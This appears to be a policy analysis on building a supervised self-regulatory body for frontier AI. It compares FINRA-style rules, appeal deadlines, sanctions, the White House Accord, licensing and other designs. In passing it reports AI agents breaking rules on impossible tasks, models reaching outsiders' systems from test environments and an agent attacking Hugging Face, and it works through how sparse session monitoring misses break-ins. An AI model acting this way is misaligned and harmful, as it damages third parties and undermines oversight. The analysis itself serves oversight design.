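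AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions immediately. An SRO should have both before it first tests a model without safeguards. It should also check that every task has a legitimate solution, since an impossible task can lead an agent to break the rules. Congress would need to decide who pays if an agent harms an outsider during a required test, because otherwise the developer and the SRO would each have reason to blame the other.

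The SRO needs to protect its findings differently from the models it tests. If a model discovers a flaw in hospital software, the software's maker needs the details at once, but the public should not get them until the flaw is fixed. Details of biological weapons should stay with the few cleared people who need them. The SRO can still publish what kind of danger it found, how serious it was and whether the developer fixed it. Otherwise, outsiders would know as little about the SRO's reviews as they do about CAISI's review of Sol.

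## Making rules, blocking a release and hearing appeals

An AI SRO would have to replace a test that no longer works within weeks, because developers release new models every few months. But if it blocked a release, the developer would need a hearing, an appeal and a decision from a government official. A single procedure for both would be either too slow for replacing tests or unfair to the developer.

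### Fast and slow tracks for rules

In April, Thomas proposed copying FINRA's two tracks for rule changes. Minor changes, such as an updated benchmark, would take effect immediately, and the supervising agency would have a limited time to suspend them. Major rules, such as a minimum testing period or a minimum share of revenue to spend on safety, would need public comment and agency approval, which the statute would require within months. In July, however, Thomas wrote that the private nondelegation doctrine requires the supervising agency to approve all new SRO rules.

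For example, if the SRO replaces 200 biology questions in a benchmark with 200 harder ones, a model that would have passed the old version could fail the new one. For that model's developer, the change is as serious as a new rule, even though the rule's wording is the same.

Congress could solve this by making a change's effect determine whether it needs prior approval. The SRO could use a new benchmark immediately to measure models and publish scores, but a bad score could not block a release until the supervisor had approved the benchmark. The deadlines below are only suggestions.

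| Change | When it takes effect | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of similar difficulty | Same day | Can suspend them within 20 days |
| New benchmark | Same day for measurement; after approval for blocking a release | Decides within 30 days |
| New duty or stricter pass mark | After public comment and approval | Decides within 90 days |
| Emergency rule | When the supervisor orders it | Must confirm it by the ordinary procedure within 90 days, or it expires |

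FINRA's deadlines would be too long for this body. The SEC has up to 240 days to decide on a disputed rule, while Hassabis suggests updating benchmarks every quarter. If the SEC took that long, the body would have replaced a benchmark twice before learning whether it could use the first one.

If the supervisor misses its deadline to decide on a proposed rule that can block a model, the SRO should be able to ask a court to order a decision. In the meantime, the SRO should be able to keep using the rule's new benchmark for measurement. An AI statute should not approve such a rule by default, as happens when the SEC misses a deadline. Treating a missed deadline as a rejection would let the supervisor defeat a rule by ignoring it.

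### Getting the SRO to write the next rule

A fast procedure doesn't help if the SRO doesn't want to use it. Thomas argues that, without outside pressure, an SRO's best strategy is to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. He would therefore let the supervisor order a standard, as FERC can, and rewrite it, as the SEC can, if the SRO's response is inadequate.

Thomas also slightly overstates the problem by saying that FERC cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response. The U.S. Code lets FERC take "such action as is necessary or appropriate" against NERC, the electric grid's SRO, to enforce its orders. FERC could punish NERC for ignoring an order, but would find it harder to punish it for a weak proposal submitted on time. Punishment wouldn't produce a better standard, so Thomas is right that the supervisor needs to be able to write one itself.

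His plan depends on who decides that a response is inadequate. A supervisor that wanted to take over the drafting could give the SRO two weeks to write a deception test, reject whatever it submitted and impose its own. Thomas's limits on the supervisor, such as public comment and judicial review, would help. Congress should also guarantee the SRO a minimum time to respond, perhaps 60 days, and require the supervisor to state in its request what the rule has to achieve. A court could then compare the SRO's response with the request.

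The electricity law's limit on deference is also worth copying. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but may not defer to it on how a standard affects competition. An AI supervisor could likewise trust the SRO's biologists on whether a test works, but decide for itself whether the test would shut out a smaller rival.

### Who should impose each sanction

In his April article, Thomas proposed letting the SRO suspend models and impose fines itself. By July, he wanted the supervisor to handle suspensions and large fines, and the SRO to impose only lighter sanctions. Frazier would go further and have an agency make, or promptly review, any decision to impose a sanction. The table follows Thomas for the mildest measures and Frazier for the rest.

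| Sanction | Example | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tests | A borderline biology score leads to more expert testing | SRO |
| Monitoring | A developer with weak safeguards reports every month on attempts to break them | SRO, with an appeal to the supervisor |
| Conditions on access | Only 50 security firms may use the model for the first month | SRO if the developer agrees; otherwise the supervisor |
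| Fines | A developer skips a required test | SRO for small fines, after a waiting period; supervisor or a court for large ones |
| Suspension | A developer must withdraw a model from sale | Supervisor |
| Exclusion | A developer may not release any frontier model | Supervisor, after a full hearing |

An SRO that kept ordering extra tests could block a model without ever refusing it, so it should need the supervisor's permission to order more after the first round.

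Conditions on access are often better than a complete ban. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Cybersecurity and Reactions from the Trump Administration* describes how, in June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to a program that gave selected participants an earlier Mythos model for cyberdefense. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary limit an emergency order to particular users, purposes or means of access.

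The electric grid is again a useful model for fines. NERC's penalties cannot take effect until the 31st day after it notifies FERC, and they must take account of the company's efforts to fix the problem. This gives the company time to appeal and a reason to fix the problem quickly.

The fines also have to be large enough to deter violations. The FRONTIER Act would let a court fine the largest developers up to $1 million a day for each violation of their duties to outside verifiers. Those developers have earned more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, so a single 30-day violation would cost at most $30 million, or 0.6 percent of that revenue. A company might well pay that to release a model a month earlier. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would make fines rise with a developer's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

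The framework also suggests stopping a developer from releasing any more models until it corrects a violation. This would put heavy pressure on the developer without taking away a product that its customers already use. As with suspension, the supervisor should make this decision.

Exclusion should be very rare. If FINRA expels a broker, customers can choose from thousands of others, but an AI SRO might have only a dozen members. Suspending the dangerous model would usually be enough. Exclusion would make more sense for a developer that repeatedly lied to testers, since nobody could trust its later submissions.

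The supervisor also needs the power to act before a violation. FERC can order compliance when a company "is about to" break a standard. An AI supervisor would need this power if a developer planned to publish a model's weights without review, because nobody could recall them afterwards.

### Coordinating a slowdown

Hassabis would let the standards body coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories "if deemed necessary", but does not say who would decide this. Unlike a sanction, a slowdown would restrict developers that had broken no rule. It is also the power that competitors could most easily use to their own advantage. A laboratory that had fallen behind would gain time to catch up, and the leader might support a limit on training that kept newcomers small.

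The SRO should therefore only recommend a slowdown and publish as much of its evidence as it safely can. The supervisor would decide whether to impose one, under a statute that specified what danger would justify it, which activity would be limited and when the limit would end. A limit on releases would do little if the danger came from models that developers used internally. A limit on large training runs would cover those models, but the SRO would need access to computing records to enforce it.

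American developers could also lose much of their lead. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models, so a three-month American pause could let foreign developers catch up unless they paused too. The delay might still be worthwhile if it gave hospitals and software companies time to prepare for a specific danger.

### A contested release

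A fictional developer submits a model for review on May 1, 2028, and plans to release it when the 30-day review ends on May 30. On May 25, biologists find that the model gives too much help with making a dangerous virus. The developer says the biologists counted several wrong answers as useful, but it also adds a new filter in case they are right.

The table shows the dispute's timeline under two sets of deadlines. The FINRA-like version is partly guesswork, because securities law sets a deadline for filing an appeal but not for deciding one. It allows four months for the first hearing, roughly what Reid & Rudiger's case took in 2026. After that, the board is assumed to take three months, the agency six months and the court a year, plus time to file each appeal.

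| Step | FINRA-like timings | Short statutory deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails the biology test | May 25, 2028 | May 25, 2028 |
| SRO tests the filter and refuses a certificate | May 30, 2028 | June 8, 2028 |
| First hearing ends | September 29, 2028 | No separate hearing |
| SRO board rules | December 29, 2028 | June 15, 2028 |
| Supervising agency rules | July 2029 | July 6, 2028 |
| Federal court rules | September 2030 | August 10, 2028 |

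#### With FINRA-like timings

If a refused model had to stay off the market during an appeal, as a refused broker does, this one would be unavailable for 14 months before any government official ruled on it.

In 2026, major releases were about three months apart. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available on July 9, and Britain's AI Security Institute published findings on GPT-6 Astra 81 days later. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after K3. At that pace, a competitor could release four or five models before the agency ruled and about nine before the court did, so a developer's model would be obsolete by the time it won its appeal.

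Allowing the model's release during the appeal would solve the developer's problem but defeat the purpose of the test. If the biologists were right, the public could use a dangerous model for more than a year.

#### With short deadlines

The faster version borrows its deadlines from the FRONTIER Act, which gives a developer seven days to respond when a verifier reports a new problem and the verifier seven more to assess the response. Under this version, the developer submits its filter by June 1, and the SRO finishes retesting it by June 8. Both dates fall after the review was due to end, but a serious problem found on day 25 is a good reason to extend the review.

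The SRO's board has a week to hear the developer, and the agency then has 21 days. That is enough time for independent biologists to regrade the disputed answers and for an agency official to hold a hearing, but not for a new study of whether the test predicts real harm. The developer should have raised any doubts about that when the supervisor was considering the benchmark, although the agency should still listen if new evidence has appeared since.

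The public should not be able to use the model in the meantime. The SRO would send its findings to the agency within 72 hours of the failed test, the FRONTIER Act's limit for reporting an imminent catastrophic risk. By May 30, the agency would issue a temporary order. The order might let 20 known business customers use the model while the developer records every biology request, or block all use if the danger were great enough. Frazier also wants Congress to decide in advance whether developers can release models with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

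The order would expire on July 6, and the developer could then release the model to everyone unless the agency had upheld the refusal.

If the agency upheld the refusal, the developer could improve the model and resubmit it, or go to court. If the agency overturned the refusal, the developer would have lost 37 days, less than half the usual time between major releases. The delay would still hurt, especially if a rival released a better model in June, but the developer would have a product worth selling.

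The court's deadline is the least realistic part. When TikTok challenged the law requiring its sale or ban, the federal appeals court in Washington took seven months to rule in 2024, even on an expedited schedule. The Supreme Court then decided the case 30 days after agreeing to hear it. Congress shouldn't rely on judges moving that quickly, so the court should be able to suspend the agency's refusal early if the developer has a strong case.

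### Whether oversight destroys the advantage of speed

Supporters of an AI SRO want a private body partly because it can move faster than a government agency. Frazier replies that the Constitution would require close government supervision of a body with the power to keep companies out of the market, and that this supervision would bring the approvals, appeals and delays the private body was supposed to avoid.

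Frazier raised a version of this concern with Google's Kent Walker on the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier and Walker, 2026). He said the SEC had steadily tightened its control over FINRA and asked whether an AI body would eventually become another slow bureaucracy. Walker agreed that these were the right questions and said Congress should learn from how earlier bodies had set up their boards and incentives. But he mostly repeated the goal that standards should keep up with the technology, rather than explaining how to reach it.

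The Constitution requires a government body to have the final say, but it doesn't require every decision to be slow. Most of an SRO's work, including writing test questions, running tests and negotiating repairs, doesn't keep anyone out of the market. If 12 members each submitted four models a year and developers contested one review in ten, the agency would hear appeals in about five of the 48 reviews. In the fast version of the biology dispute, the agency's review took only 21 days.

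Frazier accepts much of this. He says that technical standards can change continuously and that the most demanding procedures should apply only to decisions such as blocking a model. His argument therefore works better against copying FINRA unchanged than against an SRO with short deadlines.

An agency that can judge a disputed biology test in 21 days must already employ good biologists and AI specialists, so Congress could reasonably ask why it should pay for a private body that employs more of them. Checking five disputes takes far fewer people than running 48 reviews, so the agency could be much smaller than the SRO. But it would have to be larger than CAISI was in 2026, so Congress could not avoid paying for a capable agency by creating an SRO.

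### Signs that the system is failing

#### Rules that stop changing

The SRO should publish how the leading models score on each test and when it last made that test harder. Congress should worry if nearly every leading model passes the same tests for six months and the SRO does not replace them. The number of new rules would be a poor measure of whether the SRO is keeping up with the models, since it could make dozens of trivial edits.

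#### Approvals that never fail

A year without a refusal would be suspicious, but not proof of leniency. If 5 percent of models deserved to fail, the chance of 48 passing in a row would be:

0.95^48 ≈ 0.085

A perfectly strict SRO would therefore refuse nothing in about one year in 12, and the chance of two such years in a row would be less than 1 percent. Even two years without a refusal might mean that developers were fixing their models before submitting them, so the SRO should also report how many models it made developers change during review.

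The supervisor could check more directly by secretly submitting a model it knew was dangerous to the SRO. A national laboratory could prepare one by removing the safeguards from an open-weight model. If the SRO approved it, the supervisor would have clear evidence of a problem without waiting for an accident.

#### Leaks

Google wants audit reports to stay confidential, partly so that nobody can misuse security findings. One sign of a leak would be an attack that used an unpublished flaw soon after the SRO had reported it to the software's maker. If a model solved 90 percent of the secret test questions but only 60 percent of new ones that experts considered equally difficult, the developer might have obtained the secret questions, or its training data might have contained similar ones by chance. The SRO could narrow down the source of a leak by giving each group of testers a slightly different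 set of questions.

#### Selective enforcement

The government's treatment of Fable 5 in June 2026 raised this concern. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter June 26 2026* (2026). Officials might have had secret evidence that Fable was worse, but other developers had no way to know this.

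With only a dozen developers, the SRO would learn little about bias from averages. Comparing similar cases would be more useful. When a jailbreak leads to a sanction, the SRO should try the same jailbreak on every comparable model and explain any difference in treatment. Anthropic likewise wants the government to hold equally capable models to the same standards, though as the company that was shut down, it has an interest in the rule.

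#### Political use of review

A supervisor with political motives might keep changing its demands. White House officials at first said Anthropic could release its models again only if it guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Two weeks later, the Commerce Department restored some access to Mythos 5. It soon lifted the controls altogether, although Anthropic's new filter against one technique was well short of the guarantee officials had demanded.

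This doesn't prove that politics drove the decision. Officials may have learned that their first demand was unreasonable, and Axios noted that they were negotiating without established rules. The same change would be much harder to explain under a statute with a published standard.

Congress could make interference easier to spot by requiring the supervisor to record every contact with the White House about an individual model. The supervisor should also publish how often it overruled the SRO, for which companies and why. If it regularly overturned refusals for the president's allies and upheld them for his critics, courts and Congress would have a specific pattern to investigate.

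## Company auditors, licensing and other alternatives

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration adopted a much lighter arrangement than an AI SRO, in which six companies promised to monitor their own models and hire outsiders to check the monitoring. Other alternatives to the FINRA model range from a private standards board to a government license for every frontier model.

### The White House Accord

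President Trump signed the accord on September 29 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its terms almost clause by clause. Each company commits to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
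- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- A committee of independent directors that receives reports from the other three layers and oversees the repairs.

The clause about getting into computer systems followed embarrassing incidents at three AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached outsiders' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

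The accord's controls apply during training, so they should also cover a model that a company keeps for its own staff. In this respect the accord goes further than the Google and Hassabis plans, which tie review to a model's release.

The main weakness is that the auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company has a monitoring system read one in every 1,000 sessions in which its AI agents use the internet. The auditor confirms that the system reads exactly that many. If agents break into outside systems in 20 sessions, the chance that the monitor reads even one of them is:

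1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 0.02

The company would pass its audit and have a 98 percent chance of missing every break-in. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects more generally that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the signatory companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing".

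#### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to put the accord into practice. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the FTC would lead it, and Carter lists Vice President JD Vance among its members. The task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that one of its aims is to prevent too much regulation.

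The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Gold (2026) writes in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the charter started the 120-day period, which would make the task force's own report due around February 12, 2027.

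The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the five deadlines the White House then published.

| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must end |
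| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How long the timeline may be |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Whether the standards must match other companies' |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if the committee finds a violation |

The last commitment is the least firm. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by then. The committee may also be less independent than it sounds. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, for example, so he could replace a director who caused him trouble.

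#### How much of an SRO this supplies

The accord includes some of what an AI SRO would want every member to have: an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which is roughly how an industry body begins.

The accord lacks nearly everything that gives FINRA power over a reluctant firm. It does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or any foreign developer, and a signatory can leave. There is no common test for comparing the six companies. Nobody can fine a company or block a model under the accord, so there is nothing to appeal. Trump's signature also does not protect the companies from antitrust suits over their meetings.

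Consumer law provides the closest thing to a sanction. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the FTC could sue it for deception. But such a suit would punish only false claims about safety, and a company could avoid it by promising less.

Vinh Nguyen predicts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that Clayton will implicitly approve the six companies forming an SRO, and that the task force will then consider whether the government needs new legal powers over it. Clayton has relevant experience from overseeing FINRA as chairman of the SEC. The prediction is plausible, but the commitments published in December concern each company's own controls and do not include a shared body.

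Nguyen would expand the body beyond the six companies to include banks and health-care firms that use frontier models, government laboratories and public-interest groups. The new members would advise on standards. If the companies rejected their advice, the new members could complain publicly or take the matter to an official named by the task force. This would make a weak standard harder to hide, though the official would need legal authority to change it.

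### A standards board on the accounting model

Twelve days before the accord, Gadinis proposed a private standards board, a design he took from accounting. Under his proposal, auditors would judge every company by one standard rather than by its own promises.

In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards. Gadinis describes the committee as a club during its first 25 years. The SEC refused to recognize its rules unless it changed, and in 2001 the profession gave up control. Members of the new International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) worked full-time, cut their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the IASB's standards. The United States uses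 its own board, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which has much the same design.

The advantage for AI is that officials would have little opportunity to interfere in individual cases. A president might influence who joined the board, but could not order the board to fail Anthropic's next model. The auditors would also have plenty to inspect. For example, Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019.

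But accounting depends on the kind of agency Gadinis wants to avoid. American public companies hire auditors because federal securities law requires it, and they follow FASB's standards because the SEC does not accept accounts that depart from them. Auditors need supervision too. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts. Congress responded by creating the PCAOB.

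Even an independent board can give in to pressure. In the early 1990s, FASB wanted companies to count employee stock options as an expense. Technology companies objected, the Senate voted 88 to 9 in 1994 to condemn the idea, and FASB settled for disclosure in a footnote. It did not require companies to record the expense until 2004. An AI standards board could face pressure from the same companies, which now have much more money.

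AI also may not be ready for audits of this kind. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argued against holding AI evaluators strictly liable, as some financial gatekeepers are, because terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" have no settled meaning and AI has no equivalent of the independent auditor.

Gadinis can fairly answer that accounting standards also took decades to settle. A board could begin with facts that an auditor can check, such as whether the company ran a required test and who approved the release. His answer to the point about agencies is weaker. Congress could require audits and limit officials to a veto over appointments, but then nobody could stop a release when an audit went badly. The design is therefore better suited to checking companies' safety procedures than to dealing with an urgent danger in one model.

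### Private verifiers under a state license

Dean Ball proposed in 2025 that private organizations licensed by a government body compete to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers and injured patients sued the developer, the certificate would give the developer a defense. That protection could persuade even a reluctant company to join, without the compulsory membership that makes a private regulator constitutionally risky. Competition might also push verifiers to invent better and cheaper tests, whereas a single SRO would have no rival to keep it efficient.

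The same competition could ruin the scheme. A developer would want the protection at the lowest cost, so it would look for the most lenient verifier, as banks did with credit ratings before 2008. The injured patients would lose a claim because of a certificate they had no part in. Ball replies that the government could revoke a lax verifier's license, which would put its clients' protection at risk and give developers a reason to choose a strict one. That would work only if the government noticed the laxity before an accident happened.

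California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a version of this idea. The governor signed it on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), but the final law no longer seems to include the liability protection. Senator McNerney's office, which sponsored the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the agency has until January 1, 2028 to certify the first verifiers.

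Under an earlier draft, a state commission would also have written two sets of standards, one based on the minimum legal requirements and an advanced one for systems that substantially exceeded them, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The final law focuses on the verifiers and their qualifications. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

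Without the lawsuit protection, a developer has much less reason to apply. It might still want a certificate to reassure customers, or to fulfill the accord's promise of an outside auditor. California could then provide a public body to decide which auditors count as independent, which the accord lacks.

Independence will also be expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to an AI model when it investigated an OpenAI agent's attack on the technology company Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator McNerney's office. OpenAI provided the access free, and the model came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A state certificate alone would not free verifiers from that kind of dependence, but the separate fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would help.

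### Licensing by a federal agency

Congress could skip the private body and forbid companies from releasing a frontier model until an agency approves it. This is the simplest design legally, because government officials would make every binding decision and competitors would not write rules together.

The government has also shown that it will stop a release without a licensing law. In June it used export controls against Anthropic, which the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called "unprecedented". A licensing statute would at least give a developer a published standard, a deadline and a way to challenge the decision in court. Companies that fear licensing have to compare it with what happened to Fable 5 as well as with being left alone.

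The usual objection to a licensing agency is that it would be slow, short of experts and open to political pressure. CAISI's troubles in 2026 support all three concerns. The agency's staff, on civil-service salaries, would also have to run perhaps 48 reviews a year instead of hearing a handful of appeals.

Drug regulation suggests that charging companies fees can speed up government reviews. Before 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to review a new drug. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees and tied the money to targets for review times, and the usual review time fell to about a year. Fees could also pay for AI specialists if Congress exempted their jobs from the normal government pay limits. But a year is still far too long for AI, and the FDA had decades of experience that a new AI regulator would lack.

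A license also doesn't guarantee that officials do the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify every new airliner, but it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two of the planes crashed and killed 346 people, investigators found that the agency had not understood an important change to the flight-control software. An AI licensing agency without enough experts would probably rely on developers' employees in the same way, while an SRO's staff would at least work for the SRO rather than the developer.

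Licensing is therefore a better choice than an AI SRO if Congress is willing to build a large technical agency. Without one, the government would issue licenses based mostly on what the companies told it.

### Anthropic's draft bill and OpenAI's plan

Two leading developers have suggested federal laws that would not require a license. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

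The court is the best part of the draft. A judge with no stake in the AI race would have asked for evidence before letting the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models in June.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and one weakness is its requirement that a danger be "imminent." If tests found that a model would make a skilled amateur much more likely to succeed in building a biological weapon within the next few years, the danger would be serious, but the government might lose in court because it could hardly name the attacker or the date. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary provisionally suspend a model before a judge ruled, although the danger would have to be imminent there too. Unlicensed evaluators would add to the problem, since a company could choose one that had never found anything wrong.

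Anthropic could reply that judges can issue temporary orders within days when the evidence is strong. That addresses the delay but not the high standard of proof. The draft is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's call for an agency that could block releases from its first day. In addition, the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

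OpenAI's June plan relies on tests by CAISI, which could not block a release. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues for a federal tester because the government has resources no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological defense. An AI SRO would have to get all of these from the government.

Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the plan would also turn recent and pending state laws into national ones, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Developers would get one set of rules, and Congress could start from duties that companies such as OpenAI must already meet in California.

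The obvious objection to OpenAI's proposal is that a developer could read an alarming result and release the model anyway. Few companies would probably dare if the public knew the result, because lawsuits might follow and the government could use its existing powers. But CAISI's reports were halted in June, so a law based on OpenAI's proposal would need to guarantee publication.

### Self-regulation without a supervisor

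People who think the AI industry can regulate itself have one very good example, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, because they realized that another accident at any plant could close all of them. *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, takes its title from this shared risk.

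INPO sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades each plant confidentially and reports the grades to a meeting of the industry's chief executives, where a poor grade is humiliating. The industry's insurer has also used the grades to set premiums. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decade after INPO began, and the United States has had no comparable reactor accident since. Government rules also tightened over the same years and account for some of the improvement.

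AI developers partly share this motive, because a disaster caused by one company's model could bring harsh laws for all of them. There are also few enough developers for their chief executives to meet in one room, and the accord's regular meetings could become something like INPO's.

But INPO has always worked alongside a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses every reactor and can order one to shut down. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO's criticism worked only after the shutdown, when INPO told the owner's directors bluntly that their managers had failed, and the top executives left.

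Nuclear utilities also rarely compete for the same customers, so one loses little by helping another. A frontier developer that shared its best safety methods might help a rival release its models sooner.

The chemical industry's safety program shows how self-regulation can fall short when there is less outside pressure. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, American manufacturers adopted a safety code called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside inspections or real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, two management researchers, reported in 2000 that members were cutting their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the program. They suspected that some companies had joined to use its good reputation to hide poor performance.

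The accord has outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked at the time. But Responsible Care had one code for all participating companies, while the accord's six companies so far each have their own set of controls.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Must developers take part? | Whose standards? | Who can stop a release, and who reviews that? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
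| FINRA-like AI SRO | Yes, by statute | The SRO's, once an agency approves them | The supervising agency, then a court | Proposals only; draft order stalled |
| White House Accord | No | Each company's own | Only the company | Signed; first deadlines December 31 |
| Accounting-style board | Only if a law requires audits | An independent private board's | Nobody | Proposed by Gadinis |
| California's SB 813 | No | Verifiers', under state requirements | Nobody | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
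| Federal licensing | Yes, by statute | The agency's | The agency, then a court | No federal law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Duties set by statute | Evaluators need no license | A court, then higher courts | Leaked; Anthropic is revising it |
| OpenAI's plan | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | CAISI's | Nobody | Proposed in June |
| Unsupervised self-regulation | No | The industry's | Nobody outside the industry | INPO is the usual model, but it has a federal regulator beside it |

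Only the AI SRO and federal licensing combine compulsory review with an agency that can stop a release. The practical difference between them is who employs most of the experts. The other designs could still be useful as parts of either one. For example, an AI SRO could adopt Gadinis's audit standard and choose its outside testers from California's list.

### Turning the accord into a supervised SRO

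The six companies could make the first changes without anyone's permission. They could set up a nonprofit body with an independent majority on its board and have it write one standard for all their controls. The body would also choose each company's auditor and pay the auditor from a common fund. These changes would address the problem of a company passing its audit because it promised so little. If the common standard required the monitor to read one session in ten, the company in the earlier example would have about an 88 percent chance of catching at least one of the 20 break-ins.

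The administration could then reduce the antitrust risk through a supervised agreement under the Defense Production Act, give the body's cleared staff access to classified tests, and favor the body's members in federal purchasing. The Super Intelligence Force's report in February would be a good place to propose this.

Congress would have to do the rest:

- make membership compulsory for every frontier developer, including those that never signed;
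- name a supervising agency that can approve and rewrite the body's standards;
- let that agency fine companies and block models, with short deadlines for appeals;
- replace the companies' contributions with a levy they cannot withhold.

The accord leaves room for such a law, since its signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. But if a voluntary scheme seems to be working, it can become the companies' best argument against a compulsory one. Brokers kept the right to stay out of their SRO for 45 years. Congress could limit that risk by setting a date on which membership becomes compulsory unless it votes otherwise.
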